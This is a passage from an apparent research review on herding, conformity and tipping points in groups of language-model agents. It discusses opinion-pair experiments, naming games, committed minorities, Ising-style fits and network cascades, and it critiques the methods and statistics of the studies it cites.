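In an interview for *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), De Marzo acknowledges that the experiment leaves out most of what coordination usually involves, and warns against taking the results as evidence that agents can already collaborate on complex tasks. He expects that adding goals or rewards would make coordination easier.

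*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that expectation. The researchers gave each agent a random whole number from 0 to 50 and told the group that it would win only if everyone proposed the same number. No agent had a stake in which number the group chose. The agents could see one another's proposals and reasons, and the prompt told them to look at what most others were proposing.

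Groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents had 50 rounds to agree. Of 600 runs, 41.6% ended in a valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for the larger model, Qwen3-14B, and 15.8% for Qwen3-8B. The overall rate fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16. Most of the failed runs ran out of rounds.

The models are small, and some of the failures may have had little to do with disagreement, because a group that settled on one number still failed if fewer than two-thirds of its agents voted to stop. Suspicion also contributed to the failures. Qwen3-14B's success rate rose from 59.1% to 75.4% when the prompt did not mention that malicious agents might be present, although there were none in either case.

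The starting position also made consensus harder to reach than in the experiment with two labels. An agent choosing between K and Z can join whichever side is ahead, and a lead of a few agents is enough to start a herd. But when nearly every agent starts with a different number and all of them revise at once, there is no majority to follow in the first round.

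## Can a group lock into an answer its members do not favour?

A group of agents can sustain a majority for an answer that each of them would reject if its peers were evenly split. De Marzo and colleagues found that, with some models, this can happen on more than half of the questions tested. In other experiments, where agents meet in pairs and remember their encounters, groups sometimes settle on the word their members initially liked less. In this section, "threshold" mostly means the tipping fraction, which is the share of committed agents needed to move the group.

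### One hundred pairs of opinions

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* used the same setup as the earlier experiments with meaningless labels, but replaced the labels with 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as "globalism" and "nationalism". Six of the pairs were harmless, such as "cats" and "dogs". De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5 mini, mostly in groups of 50.

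For each model and pair, they measured the response curve and fitted the S-shaped formula to it. The curve's steepness gives the majority force β, and the position of its midpoint gives the bias h. The formula fit nearly all the curves. This is stronger evidence for the formula than the results with neutral labels, because swapping those labels had made every curve symmetrical.

Each fitted curve is plotted as a point with coordinates β and h. The boundary derived earlier for revising groups marks the largest bias that an opposing majority can withstand, and a group inside it is bistable. More than 60% of the pairs lay inside the boundary for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and about 30% for GPT-5 mini (labelled ChatGPT in the paper).

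These shares overstate how often a group could hold an answer its members clearly reject. A pair on which agents have no preference (h = 0) counts as bistable whenever β is above 1, but in that case there is no preference for the group to settle against. The shares also depend on the prompt's wording. De Marzo and colleagues tried five prompt openings on three models and found the S-shape every time, but β and h shifted. They acknowledge that a pair can be bistable under one prompt and not under another.

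They also expect the problem to grow as models become more capable, because stronger models tend to have a higher β. Their comparisons within model families support this only modestly. The larger model usually had the higher β, but the difference was large only for Qwen2.5.

### A pair that locks in and a pair that does not

Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents can settle on the answer they favour or lock into the other one, depending on how many agents start with each. De Marzo and colleagues ran 25 groups from each of seven starting splits. When the choice was between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", groups that started evenly split always settled on gender self-identification. When 70% of the agents started with biological sex classification, some groups settled on it and others on gender self-identification. When 90% started with it, nearly every group stayed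 with it.

When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups of the same model moved to renewable energy from every starting split. Whether the starting split affects the outcome depends on the model as well as the question. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents moved towards gender self-identification wherever they started.

The Gemma groups therefore kept the answer they disfavoured because most members already held it at the start, rather than drifting into it from an even split.

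To test the map on more pairs, De Marzo and colleagues drew 20 at random for each model and started ten groups per pair at 95 to 5 against the bias. In these 1,800 runs, the boundary separated the pairs whose groups kept the opposing majority from those whose groups returned to their default. Because the response curve determines how a group without memory behaves, the test mainly confirms that the fitted curves are accurate close to unanimity.

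A group of 50 can be inside the boundary without being stuck for long. At β = 1.5 and h = 0.1, the formula implies that an opposing majority lasts about 40 rounds on average. At β = 3 with the same bias, it lasts more than a trillion rounds. Both pairs of values would count equally towards the 60%.

A small group can also settle against its bias by chance. At β = 3 and h = 0.1, about 7% of groups of 50 that start evenly split would do so, compared with about one in a million groups of 500. However, larger groups take far longer to leave an opposing majority. They may also be bistable on more questions, because the bias tended to shrink as groups grew in the tests with 20 to 500 agents.

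### Committed agents and hysteresis

De Marzo and colleagues next measured how much pressure a majority withstands by adding committed agents, which always hold the same option, to a group of 50 regular agents. They express the tipping fraction as z, the number of committed agents divided by the number of regular ones. With 25 committed agents, z is 0.5, although they make up a third of the whole group.

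Committed agents change the split that regular agents see, and they also dilute the regular agents' influence on one another. Suppose the regular agents lean towards their default answer with bias h, and all the committed agents hold the other answer. Rearranging the equation in the paper shows that the regular agents then behave like a group with

majority force β/(1 + z) and bias (1 + z)h − z.

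As z rises, the new bias turns against the default answer and the new majority force weakens. The default majority collapses when the point given by these two values crosses the boundary on the map. The table gives the tipping fractions for β = 2, with the share of the whole group in brackets.

| Bias towards the default (h) | z needed to leave the default answer | z needed to return to it |
|---|---|---|
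| 0 | 0.19 (16%) | 0.19 (16%) |
| 0.1 | 0.28 (22%) | 0.11 (10%) |
| 0.2 | 0.40 (28%) | 0.04 (4%) |

A stronger bias makes the default majority more stable and the opposing one more fragile, so a model's tipping fraction varies from question to question.

The researchers started with 30 agents committed to one option, reduced them to none, added agents committed to the other option until there were 30, and then reversed the sequence. On Gemma's gender pair, the regular agents kept their majority up to a critical value of z and then switched abruptly. They switched back at a different value, which is hysteresis. Across all models and pairs, the observed tipping fractions scatter around the predicted ones, and their averages follow the prediction closely. The fractions vary widely between pairs, and De Marzo and colleagues report that in some cases a committed minority of less than 10% was enough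 to tip the group.

The speed of the sweep weakens it as evidence of hysteresis. The researchers waited only 50 steps after each change in the number of committed agents before measuring. If a step is one agent's choice, as it is elsewhere in the paper, more than a third of the regular agents had not yet revised their choices. A group that responds slowly would switch at different points on the way out and back even if it had only one settling point. The sweep also ended at z = 0.6, so the comparison leaves out any majority that could withstand more than that.

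A simpler experiment, in which committed agents joined the group temporarily, gives stronger evidence. On the gender pair, 35 committed agents shifted the group's majority, and the shift lasted after they left. On "renewable energy" against "non-renewable energy", the group returned to its original majority once the committed agents left, even though there had been 225, more than four for each regular agent.

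### Misaligned with what?

De Marzo and colleagues call a majority "misaligned" when it opposes the answer the group would reach from an even split. For example, a group that normally settles on dogs is misaligned if it settles on cats. They also warn that such a group "would systematically deviate from human values". The experiment doesn't show this, and if the group's default answer were harmful, the misaligned majority would be the better one.

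The claim that the agents are "individually aligned" is also uncertain, because the fitted bias h comes from agents that were reading a list of their peers' opinions. An agent answering alone might lean differently.

The options are labels of a few words, without arguments or consequences. An agent that replies "fossil fuels" doesn't have to defend or act on that choice. β and h could both differ in a task where the agent has evidence to weigh.

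The researchers also switched reasoning off, or set it to the minimum, in the models that offer it. Reasoning halved conformity in the tests by Soffer and colleagues. It also weakened the effect of group labels. With reasoning on, a wrong majority from the model's own group raised conformity only from 6.7% to 8.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), models answered alone and then learned that several peers unanimously disagreed. Reasoning was the only intervention that made them both better at resisting wrong peers and readier to accept right ones.

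That result comes from exam subjects in which the models could reliably work out the answer. The choice between globalism and nationalism has no correct answer, so reasoning may do less to free a group from an opposing majority.

The last objection is that the agents have no memory. An agent that remembers its own choices might stick to them, which could preserve an opposing majority but could also stop one from forming.

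### Agents that meet in pairs

The naming game is a standard experiment on how conventions arise. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran it with groups of 24 agents. Each group used one of four models, three from the Llama family and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The program picks two agents at random, and each names a letter without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. The prompt describes a two-player game and never mentions a group.

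Every group choosing from ten letters settled on a single letter. This happened within about 15 rounds for every model except the oldest, Llama 2. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed.

When the only options were Q and M, groups of Llama 3.1 70B agents settled on M more often than on Q. Individual agents with an empty memory picked M 50.8% of the time in 10,000 trials, which is consistent with no preference. Ashery and colleagues traced the groups' preference to the agents' first few encounters. An agent almost always kept its letter after one match and switched after one mismatch.

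If two mismatched agents both switch, they swap letters and the totals stay the same, so any drift must come from how agents respond to longer histories. Those responses were not symmetrical. An agent that had played M and then Q, meeting the opposite letter each time, chose M next 85% of the time, while an agent with the mirror-image history chose Q only 45% of the time. By the third encounter, agents were choosing M about 56% of the time overall, and the lead grew in later encounters.

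Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that such conventions are spontaneous. They showed the rules to 14 models and asked whether the setup resembled any known theory. Most models identified it as a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move. Fewer predicted that all the players would converge. The agents could therefore be reproducing descriptions of such games from their training data.

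Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models they queried all responded as if they were facing a single opponent. If agents had followed the strategy recommended in those responses and kept their first successful letter forever, different pairs would have locked into different letters and the group would never have agreed. They also point out that knowing the game gives no reason to favour one letter over another. This last argument is convincing for the collective bias but less so for convergence itself, because general knowledge of coordination games could easily lead an agent to adopt the letter it has recently met most often.

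Longer memory makes agreement harder. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran 432 naming games with ten letters and 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, each linked to three others. In loosely clustered networks, the share of pairs choosing the same letter near the end fell from 99.6% with a memory of two encounters to 85.2% with a memory of ten. Longer memory also left more letters in use in tightly clustered networks. This suggests that longer memory could leave a group divided instead of locked into one answer its members do not favour.

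### When the group reverses its members' preference

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the group, using four models and eleven pairs of socially charged words, such as "man" and "woman". Querying a model for every choice would have been too expensive in large groups, so they first recorded each model's probability of picking either word given each of the 1,365 possible memories. Simulated agents then drew their choices from these probabilities.

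Recorded probabilities seem to be a sound substitute for live answers. The 2025 preprint of *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* compares the two for 64 memories of one model and finds a significant difference at the 5% level in only four, about as many as chance would produce.

Flint and colleagues found three patterns in groups of 24 agents. Some groups amplified the preference that agents had before their first encounter, some developed a preference although the agents began neutral, and some reversed their members' preference. For example, Llama 3.1 agents with an empty memory preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

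The formula with β and h cannot produce such a reversal in a large group that starts evenly split, because the bias is fixed and the group follows it. In the naming game, agents' preferences change with experience. An agent that initially favoured "straight" may favour "gay" after several encounters, so members may no longer disfavour the answer by the time the group settles on it. Flint and colleagues also call the mismatch "misalignment", but say the term does not refer to human values.

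Group size made the outcome more predictable. GPT-4o agents with an empty memory were neutral between "White" and "African", but their groups increasingly settled on "African":

| Agents in the group | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that settled on "African" | 60% | 72% | 98% | 100% |

A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large enough group luck averages out and the collective preference always wins. The size at which this happens ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and words. Beyond that size, chance is too weak to carry a group to the other word, as in the calculation with 50 and 500 agents above. This threshold is different from the three defined at the start, and it isn't a critical point.

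Large groups could still hold the less favoured word if they started with it. According to the preprint's figures, both unanimous states are stable in 32 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, including all those for GPT-4o and Phi-4. De Marzo and colleagues found the same type of bistability, but the agents in the preprint have a memory and theirs did not.

### How many committed agents overturn a convention?

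Ashery and colleagues started groups in full agreement on one of two letters, filled every agent's memory with successful matches on that letter, and added committed agents that always named the other letter. The smallest share of committed agents that changed the convention ranged from 2% (about one agent in a group of 48) to 67%. The letter that groups preferred when they started with empty memories usually took more committed agents to overturn. With one model, Llama 3.1 70B, groups abandoned the less preferred letter without any committed agents.

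*Indirect tipping* reports that these shares can rise or fall as groups grow, depending on the model and the words, but settle at a stable value. This meets one of the tests for a phase transition set out at the start, that the change happens at a stable point in large groups. The stable values can differ widely. In groups of DeepSeek agents, a share of 3% was enough to replace one word for an emotion with another, while the reverse change took more than 63%.

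In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) measured the tipping fraction, which is the share of committed agents at which half of 200 runs changed convention. They simulated groups of 10,000 using the probabilities recorded in the group-size study. The table gives the median tipping fraction over the word pairs, as a share of the whole group. The "strong" word is the one that groups prefer when they start without a convention.

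| Model | Strong word, anyone can meet | Weak word, anyone can meet | Strong word, four contacts each | Weak word, four contacts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 0.2% | 31% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 10% | 12% | 5% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 23% | 42% | 7% |
| Phi-4 | 29% | 26% | 13% | 10% |

For GPT-4o and Phi-4, a convention that looks stable when any two agents can meet is much easier to overturn when each agent has only four contacts. Limiting contacts can also change which word becomes the convention. When all GPT-4o agents could meet, at least 99.5% of groups chose "tall" over "short", but when each agent had four contacts, at least 94.5% chose "short".

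The medians exclude conventions that collapsed without any committed agents. One of these was agreement on "short" among Llama agents. The preprint's figures list that agreement as stable, so a state can pass the test for stability and still not last.

The tipping fractions in the naming game and the opinion experiments are the same kind of threshold, but they aren't directly comparable. De Marzo and colleagues divide the number of committed agents by the number of regular agents, not by the size of the whole group, so a committed share of 67% in the naming game corresponds to z = 2. The agents' incentives and information also differ. In the naming game they earn points for matching a partner and see only their own recent encounters, while in the opinion experiments they see everyone's choice and earn nothing. For most models, Ashery and colleagues also required the change to happen within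 30 rounds, and a longer limit might have lowered their figures.

As Ashery and colleagues note, an experiment with people playing a similar game found a tipping fraction of about 25%, and theoretical models predict between 10% and 40%. Some of the values for language models fall in that range, but they run from zero to 67%, so the overlap is weak evidence that agents and people change conventions in the same way.

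## Do the agents follow one another or a preference they all share?

A group's final tally doesn't show whether its members influenced one another. This is a particular problem with copies of one model, which share its leanings. It affects two studies that looked for a phase transition in groups of agents. In one, a shared preference for a word explains most of the agreement. In the other, the agents seem to influence one another, but it is unclear how much. In this section, "threshold" means the critical point, which is a strength of influence.

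### Reading influence from an update log

An update log records what each agent saw and what it then answered. Suppose each agent sees four neighbours, and let k be the number answering "yes" minus the number answering "no", so k is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. Agents that only follow their neighbours say "yes" half the time at k = 0 and more often as k rises, while agents that only follow a shared preference say "yes" equally often at every k.

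Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, measures both effects at once. It fits a straight line to the log-odds of "yes", the logarithm of the chance of "yes" divided by the chance of "no":

log-odds = 2(H + Jk).

The coupling J is the pull of a single neighbour, and H is the shared preference. J and H describe the same S-shaped response curve as the majority force β and the bias h, but in different units. An agent with four neighbours sees a group opinion of m = k/4, so β = 4J and h = H/(4J).

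The fit works only if agents saw a variety of splits. Suppose a group stays near m = 0.8 for a whole run. Unbiased agents with β = 1.37 would keep it there, but so would agents that ignore one another and say "yes" 90% of the time. Even agents that tend to oppose the majority could keep it there if their bias toward "yes" were strong enough.

### A grid of agents answering yes or no

De Nobili's *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* applied this method to three small open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters). The agents sit on a square grid whose edges wrap around, so each has four neighbours. The program picks an agent at random, tells it the states of its neighbours, and asks which state it would like, "yes" or "no". The grids had 10 to 35 agents per side, and the study used about a billion model calls.

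At low sampling temperatures, the groups became almost unanimous. Agreement among Llama and Phi agents fell as the temperature rose. But in the fits for all three models, the shared preference was far stronger than the coupling between agents.

Llama had the strongest coupling, about 0.35 at the lowest temperature, where H was about 2.8. The table converts these values into the chance that an agent picks the favoured word.

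| Neighbours holding the favoured word, out of four | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama agents, as fitted | 94% | 98.5% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.98% |
| Agents with the same coupling and no preference | 6% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 94% |

A Llama agent would pick the favoured word 94% of the time even if all its neighbours held the other word. The group would therefore have become nearly unanimous even if the agents had not influenced one another.

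De Nobili expresses the imbalance as H/J, the ratio of the preference to the pull of one neighbour. For Llama, this ratio is about 8. Four neighbours that agree have a combined pull of 1.4, half the strength of the preference.

A coupling of 0.35 corresponds to β = 1.4, which would sustain a majority of about 91 to 9 in a large, well-mixed, unbiased group. A square grid needs stronger coupling, because chance imbalances among only four neighbours disrupt agreement more easily. In the exact solution of the Ising model on this grid, the critical coupling is ½ ln(1 + √2), or 0.441, which is β = 1.76. So even without their preference, Llama agents on a large grid would stay divided. Mistral's coupling was between 0.1 and 0.2 (β = 0.4 to 0.8), and Phi's was near zero.

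The figure of 0.35 may be too high. De Nobili added half a "yes" and half a "no" to the count at each k, because the log-odds are infinite when every reply at some k is "yes". Suppose agents say "yes" in all 10,000 updates with four agreeing neighbours and in all 100 updates with evenly split neighbours. The adjusted log-odds are 9.9 and 5.3, which gives a coupling of about 0.57 even though the neighbours made no difference. Llama's replies at the lowest temperature were nearly all the same, so this adjustment could account for part of its measured coupling.

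The words "yes" and "no" probably account for much of the preference, as they did in the experiments of De Marzo and colleagues. De Nobili also reports that changing the prompt can greatly alter the balance between coupling and preference. The result therefore applies to three small models with one prompt, and larger models choosing between neutral labels may behave differently. Shared preferences can also matter in longer exchanges. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) reports that biases from training strongly influenced the outcome of agents' discussions, depending on the topic.

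De Nobili concludes that agreement among copies of a model is informative only when the agents' influence on one another (coupling) outweighs their shared preference. De Nobili is right to discount agreement that comes from a shared preference, since 100 agents following one preference provide no more evidence than one agent. But agents that copy one another don't provide independent evidence either, as information cascades show. Agreement is most informative when agents reach the same answer for separate reasons.

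### Why one exponent matched the magnet's

De Nobili also found that the peak in the fluctuations of m grows as the side length of the grid raised to the power 1.02 for Llama, 1.75 for Phi and 2.01 for Mistral. The power would be 1.75 for all three if they had the same type of transition as the Ising magnet.

De Nobili considers Phi's match a coincidence. In a magnet, the power of 7/4 arises because distant parts of the grid become correlated near the critical point, and agents with almost no coupling cannot become correlated in this way. Phi's peak is sharp because its preference falls from about 2.7 to near zero over a temperature range of only 0.2. The match could also easily be due to chance because the measured power has an uncertainty of 0.13 and comes from grids of only 10 to 24 agents per side.

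But a rapidly weakening preference can't explain why the peak grows with the grid. De Nobili measures fluctuations as the number of agents times the variance of |m|, divided by the temperature. If agents ignore one another, the variance is inversely proportional to the number of agents, so this measure stays the same as the grid grows.

Pooling different runs could explain the growth, at least for Mistral. In half of the runs, the program swapped "yes" and "no" to balance out the preference, and De Nobili combined both halves when calculating the peak. At a temperature of 1.2, |m| was about 1.0 in one half of the Mistral runs and 0.5 in the other. The calculation counts this difference as a fluctuation, and its contribution grows in proportion to the number of agents, which is the grid's side length to the power of 2. On the largest grid, with 1,225 agents, the difference alone would produce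 a peak of about 64, compared with the reported peak of about 80.

The difference between the two halves more likely comes from an asymmetry in the program, such as the order in which the prompt offers the words or the way the program handles malformed replies, than from Mistral's strong preference, which is De Nobili's explanation. Swapping the words everywhere only renames the two states, so the halves should mirror each other however strong the preference is. The asymmetry makes the exponents weaker evidence than the fitted couplings, which don't depend on the size of the peaks.

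### Asking again without peers

Repeating the experiment without peers separates influence from everything else more directly. Hao, Wu and colleagues did this in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), using five GPT-4o agents and multiple-choice exam questions. The agents first answered alone. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again under several conditions, always starting from the same first answer. In one condition it only reconsidered its answer, and in another it also saw its peers' answers.

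Agents changed 37% of their answers without seeing their peers' answers and 47% after seeing them. Counting every change as conformity would overstate the peers' net effect almost fivefold.

The net effect can hide changes that cancel out, so Hao and colleagues also looked at agents that kept their answer when reconsidering alone. Of these, 29% switched to a peer's answer after seeing it. This figure probably overstates peer influence, because some would have switched on another attempt anyway. On a second set of questions, identical first-round prompts produced different answers 22% of the time. The control matters more for some models than for others, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers without peers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

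*BOUNDARY_SYNC* (Liu, 2026) used a different control, replacing the peers' views with unrelated Wikipedia text. Five GPT-4o agents with different personas repeatedly estimated probabilities. Their estimates shifted about 20% less than those of isolated agents when they received a summary of their peers' estimates, and about 8% more when they received the unrelated text. But the peer summary also reminded each agent of its own previous estimate, which may account for some of the reduction.

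Influence is also easier to establish when a group ends up against its members' initial preference, because that preference alone cannot produce such a result. This happened in some of the groups in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*.

### Debates that end in a biased consensus

Okawa studied debates in which agents revise their choices over several rounds. For such a group, the formula for the next round is

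m(next) = tanh[(λρNm + B)/T],

plus some random variation. Here λ is the pull of one peer, N is the number of agents, ρ is the share of the others that each agent sees, B is the agents' bias and T is the sampling temperature. The majority force is therefore λρN/T, and the critical point is where it reaches about 1:

λρN/T ≳ 1.

An agent that sees ten peers at T = 1 would need a λ of only about 0.1, because the formula adds up the influence of every peer. The next section covers whether real agents add up influence this way.

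Okawa tested the formula on two tasks without a right answer. Agents chose between the symbols O and I, or decided whether Jane or John should do a task. Okawa also added a controlled bias to the model's internal score for one option. In groups of GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.1 405B agents, even a weak bias led to near-unanimity at low temperatures, but only a strong bias did so at high temperatures. A diagram of the final majority against bias and temperature looks much like the theory's phase diagram for 11 agents.

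But isolated agents would produce a similar diagram. Setting λ to zero leaves m = tanh(B/T), which also approaches unanimity as temperature falls. Treating the diagram as evidence that agents follow one another would repeat the mistake described at the start, where a slight individual preference looked like order emerging from disorder.

Two of Okawa's other results are better evidence of influence. Agents gave their first answers independently, and at low temperatures the majority then grew to near-consensus within a few rounds. The final majority was smaller when each agent saw fewer peers' answers, which would not happen if agents ignored them. A run in which agents revised without seeing peers' answers would show how much of the growth is due to influence, since Hao and colleagues found that agents often change their answers anyway.

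Okawa saw the same pattern in two more realistic tasks. In one, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents proposed ways to invest $10,000, and Okawa measured the share they put into American assets. In the other, six agents, all GPT-3.5 or all GPT-4, judged pairs of answers, one written by each model, and Okawa measured how much they favoured their own model's answers. At temperatures below 0.5, the groups quickly settled on a biased choice and performed worse.

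Okawa describes the change as "a finite-size crossover consistent with an underlying phase transition", which is appropriately cautious for groups of about ten agents. In simulations of the formula, the change sharpens as groups grow, but only experiments with larger groups of language-model agents could show whether the same happens with them.

Two further tests can't count as evidence for or against the formula, because the paper contradicts itself about their results. In one, agents saw how confident their peers were. The text says that this increased λ, but a figure caption says that it reduced λ. In the other, a prompt made agents more sycophantic (eager to please). The text and caption agree that this increased λ, which should strengthen consensus, but the text also says that all the interventions weakened consensus, "consistent with our theory".

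### The GPT models that seem to oppose the majority

Okawa also used the change in m between rounds to estimate λ and the bias for 11 models. The Llama models and the base version of Qwen had a positive λ and little gender bias, and DeepSeek V3 had the largest λ. The GPT models had a negative λ.

Okawa interprets this as weaker conformity, but in the formula a negative λ means that agents move away from the majority. Interaction would then reduce a shared bias. For example, if isolated agents favoured one option by 73 to 27, a majority force of −0.5 would reduce that lead to about 66 to 34. Yet Okawa reports that groups of only GPT-4.1 agents amplified weak biases, and De Marzo and colleagues found that earlier models in the GPT-4 family follow the majority.

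The fit may not have separated bias from influence correctly. If the estimated bias is too high, an estimate of λ that is too low can compensate for it, and the GPT models also had the widest range of estimated biases. Okawa reduced this risk by varying the added bias, so that m took many values. But the fit assumes that the added bias has the same effect in every round, and an error there could distort the estimate of λ.

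The prompt is another possible cause. It lists the other agents' answers, followed by the instruction "update your answer", which may suggest that the answer should change. In a test of similar wording by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o changed 9% of its answers after a neutral request to answer again and 17% after an explicit request to reconsider. Researchers could test whether GPT-4.1 really opposes majorities by showing it every possible split of answers from invented peers, with neutral wording.

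### Mixing different models

If copies of one model share a preference, mixing models with different preferences should make a biased consensus less likely. Okawa compared groups of three identical agents with groups made up of one GPT-4.1, one Llama 405B and one DeepSeek agent. As the added bias varied, the final m ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in the groups of identical agents and from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed groups.

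Some of this narrowing would happen without any interaction, because the average of three models' results always lies between the highest and the lowest. The formula's close predictions of the mixed groups' results are more informative, because its parameters were estimated only from the identical groups.

How much mixing models weakens herding depends on how they differ. In a large group of unbiased agents, the average β determines whether a lasting majority can form. A mixture of agents with β = 3, 1.5 and 0.3 still forms one, because their average is 1.6. Opposing biases weaken herding more. If every agent has β = 1.5, but half have a bias of h = 0.6 towards K and half have the same bias towards Z, the slope of their average response at an even split falls from 1.5 to 0.73, which is too low for a lasting majority.

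De Marzo and colleagues compared nine models across 100 pairs of opinions and found that most models' biases were positively correlated, especially within the same model family. Mixing models may therefore do more to cancel a preference for a particular letter than to cancel a shared political leaning.

Okawa also tested groups whose agents had different temperatures. The table compares groups in which every agent had a temperature of 1.5 with groups in which the agents' temperatures were spread around 1.5, and gives the standard error of each average.

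| Measure | Same temperature | Mixed temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| Investment: bias | 0.918 ± 0.010 | 0.898 ± 0.010 |
| Investment: return above the market | 1.52 ± 0.11 | 1.61 ± 0.12 |
| Judging: bias | 0.895 ± 0.038 | 0.876 ± 0.003 |
| Judging: agreement with people | 0.869 ± 0.010 | 0.878 ± 0.015 |

Every difference in the table is small enough to be due to chance, although Okawa concludes that mixing temperatures reduces bias and improves performance. The formula also gives little reason to expect an effect, because the majority force depends on 1/T, and spreading the temperatures this little changes the average of 1/T by less than 1%, which would make herding slightly stronger.

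### Is sampling temperature the noise in the physics model?

Raising the sampling temperature weakened agreement in both the grid and the debates, but it barely changed the response curves that De Marzo and colleagues measured with neutral labels. In their later study with real opinions, they tested Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B at temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and both β and h stayed nearly the same.

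For a one-word reply to a fixed prompt, temperature does act as noise, because the program divides the log-odds by it. Doubling the temperature therefore halves both J and H in the lattice fit. De Nobili observed both falling, but only a change in their ratio would show that temperature alters the balance between influence and preference. De Nobili also found that J and H fell at different rates in different models. Dividing by the temperature can't explain this, but the adjustment for unanimous replies or malformed replies at high temperatures might.

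The conflicting results could come from differences in the prompts. An agent on the grid sees only four words, which can appear in 16 arrangements, so most of the variation in its replies must come from sampling. In the experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, most of the variation probably comes from the lists, which have new random names and a new order every time.

Suppose an agent always sees the same prompt and its log-odds for K are 2 at a temperature of 1. It picks K 88% of the time at that temperature and 98% at 0.5. Now suppose its log-odds vary from list to list, following a bell curve with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 5. Over many lists, it picks K about 65% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 66% at 0.1. Changing the temperature has almost no effect because most of the randomness in the agent's choices comes from random differences between the lists.

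This explanation hasn't been tested directly. An experimenter could test it by adding random names to the grid prompts, or by showing agents the same fixed list many times at several temperatures. If the explanation is right, temperature should matter less in the first experiment and more in the second.

Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all randomness. The GPT-4o agents in Hao and colleagues' study ran at temperature zero and still often gave different answers to the same question.

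When agents write out their reasoning, temperature affects every word, and its effect on the final answer is harder to predict. *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (2025) reports that higher temperatures made agents less likely to agree in the first round and more likely to agree late or not at all. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), raising the temperature from 0.4 to 0.7 made the first answers of Qwen2.5-7B agents more varied. By the third round of debate, though, consensus was only slightly lower than at 0.4 (87% instead of 90% on one set of questions, and 82.5% instead of 83.5% on another).

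## Does the threshold change with the number of peers an agent sees?

In the most detailed test so far, agents with many contacts acted when a smaller share of their contacts had acted than agents with few contacts did. In this section, an agent's "threshold" is the share of its contacts that must have acted for it to become more likely than not to act. The "tipping seed" is the share of agents that must adopt at the start for a cascade to reach half the network.

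### When one active contact is enough

Duncan Watts's 2002 paper *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks* models a network of people with thresholds like those in Granovetter's crowd. Each person sees only their own contacts and joins once a certain fraction of them has joined. If the first people to join are few and scattered, hardly anyone has two contacts who have joined at the start, so the cascade can grow only through people who need just one.

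Suppose everyone has a threshold of 20%. If everyone has five contacts, one active contact makes up 20%, so each new adopter triggers its other four contacts and the cascade spreads through the network. If everyone has six contacts, one active contact makes up only 17%, so the cascade never starts.

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, write Watts's condition for networks in which people have different numbers of contacts as

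Σ q_k (k − 1) F(1, k) > 1.

F(1, k) is the chance that an agent with k contacts acts after just one of them has, and q_k is the chance that an agent reached along a randomly chosen link has k contacts. The factor is k − 1 because one of the k contacts has already acted and triggered the agent. The sum is the average number of further agents that each new adopter triggers on its own. When the sum is above 1, even a tiny seed can spread across the network.

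The effect of seeing more peers depends on whether agents respond to the fraction or the number of their contacts who have joined. In Granovetter's crowd this made no difference, because everyone saw the same 100 people. On a network, well-connected agents hold a cascade back if agents respond to the fraction, but lead it if they respond to the number. Suppose 5% of all agents have shared a post. If agents join once 20% of their contacts have shared it, an agent with 10 contacts has a 9% chance of having seen enough shares to join, and an agent with 100 contacts has almost no chance. If agents join once two contacts have shared it, the chance is still 9% for the agent with 10 contacts but 96% for the agent with 100.

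### Two out of ten and twenty out of a hundred

Baumann and Starnini tested which rule a language model follows. They used Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, and four political posts: "Migration must be limited", "Migration must be stopped", "The police should be defunded" and "Everybody should have the right to own a gun". They told the model that it was a social media user trying to maximise engagement, showed it one post, and stated how many of the peers it followed supported the post, for example "20 out of 100". The model answered yes or no to sharing the post.

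The experiment used 200 queries for every combination of supporters and contacts, at 147 different numbers of contacts from 1 to 155, or about two million queries per post. The table gives the range of thresholds across the four posts. Its last column is calculated from the second column.

| Contacts | Threshold as a share of contacts | Threshold as a number of contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
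| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

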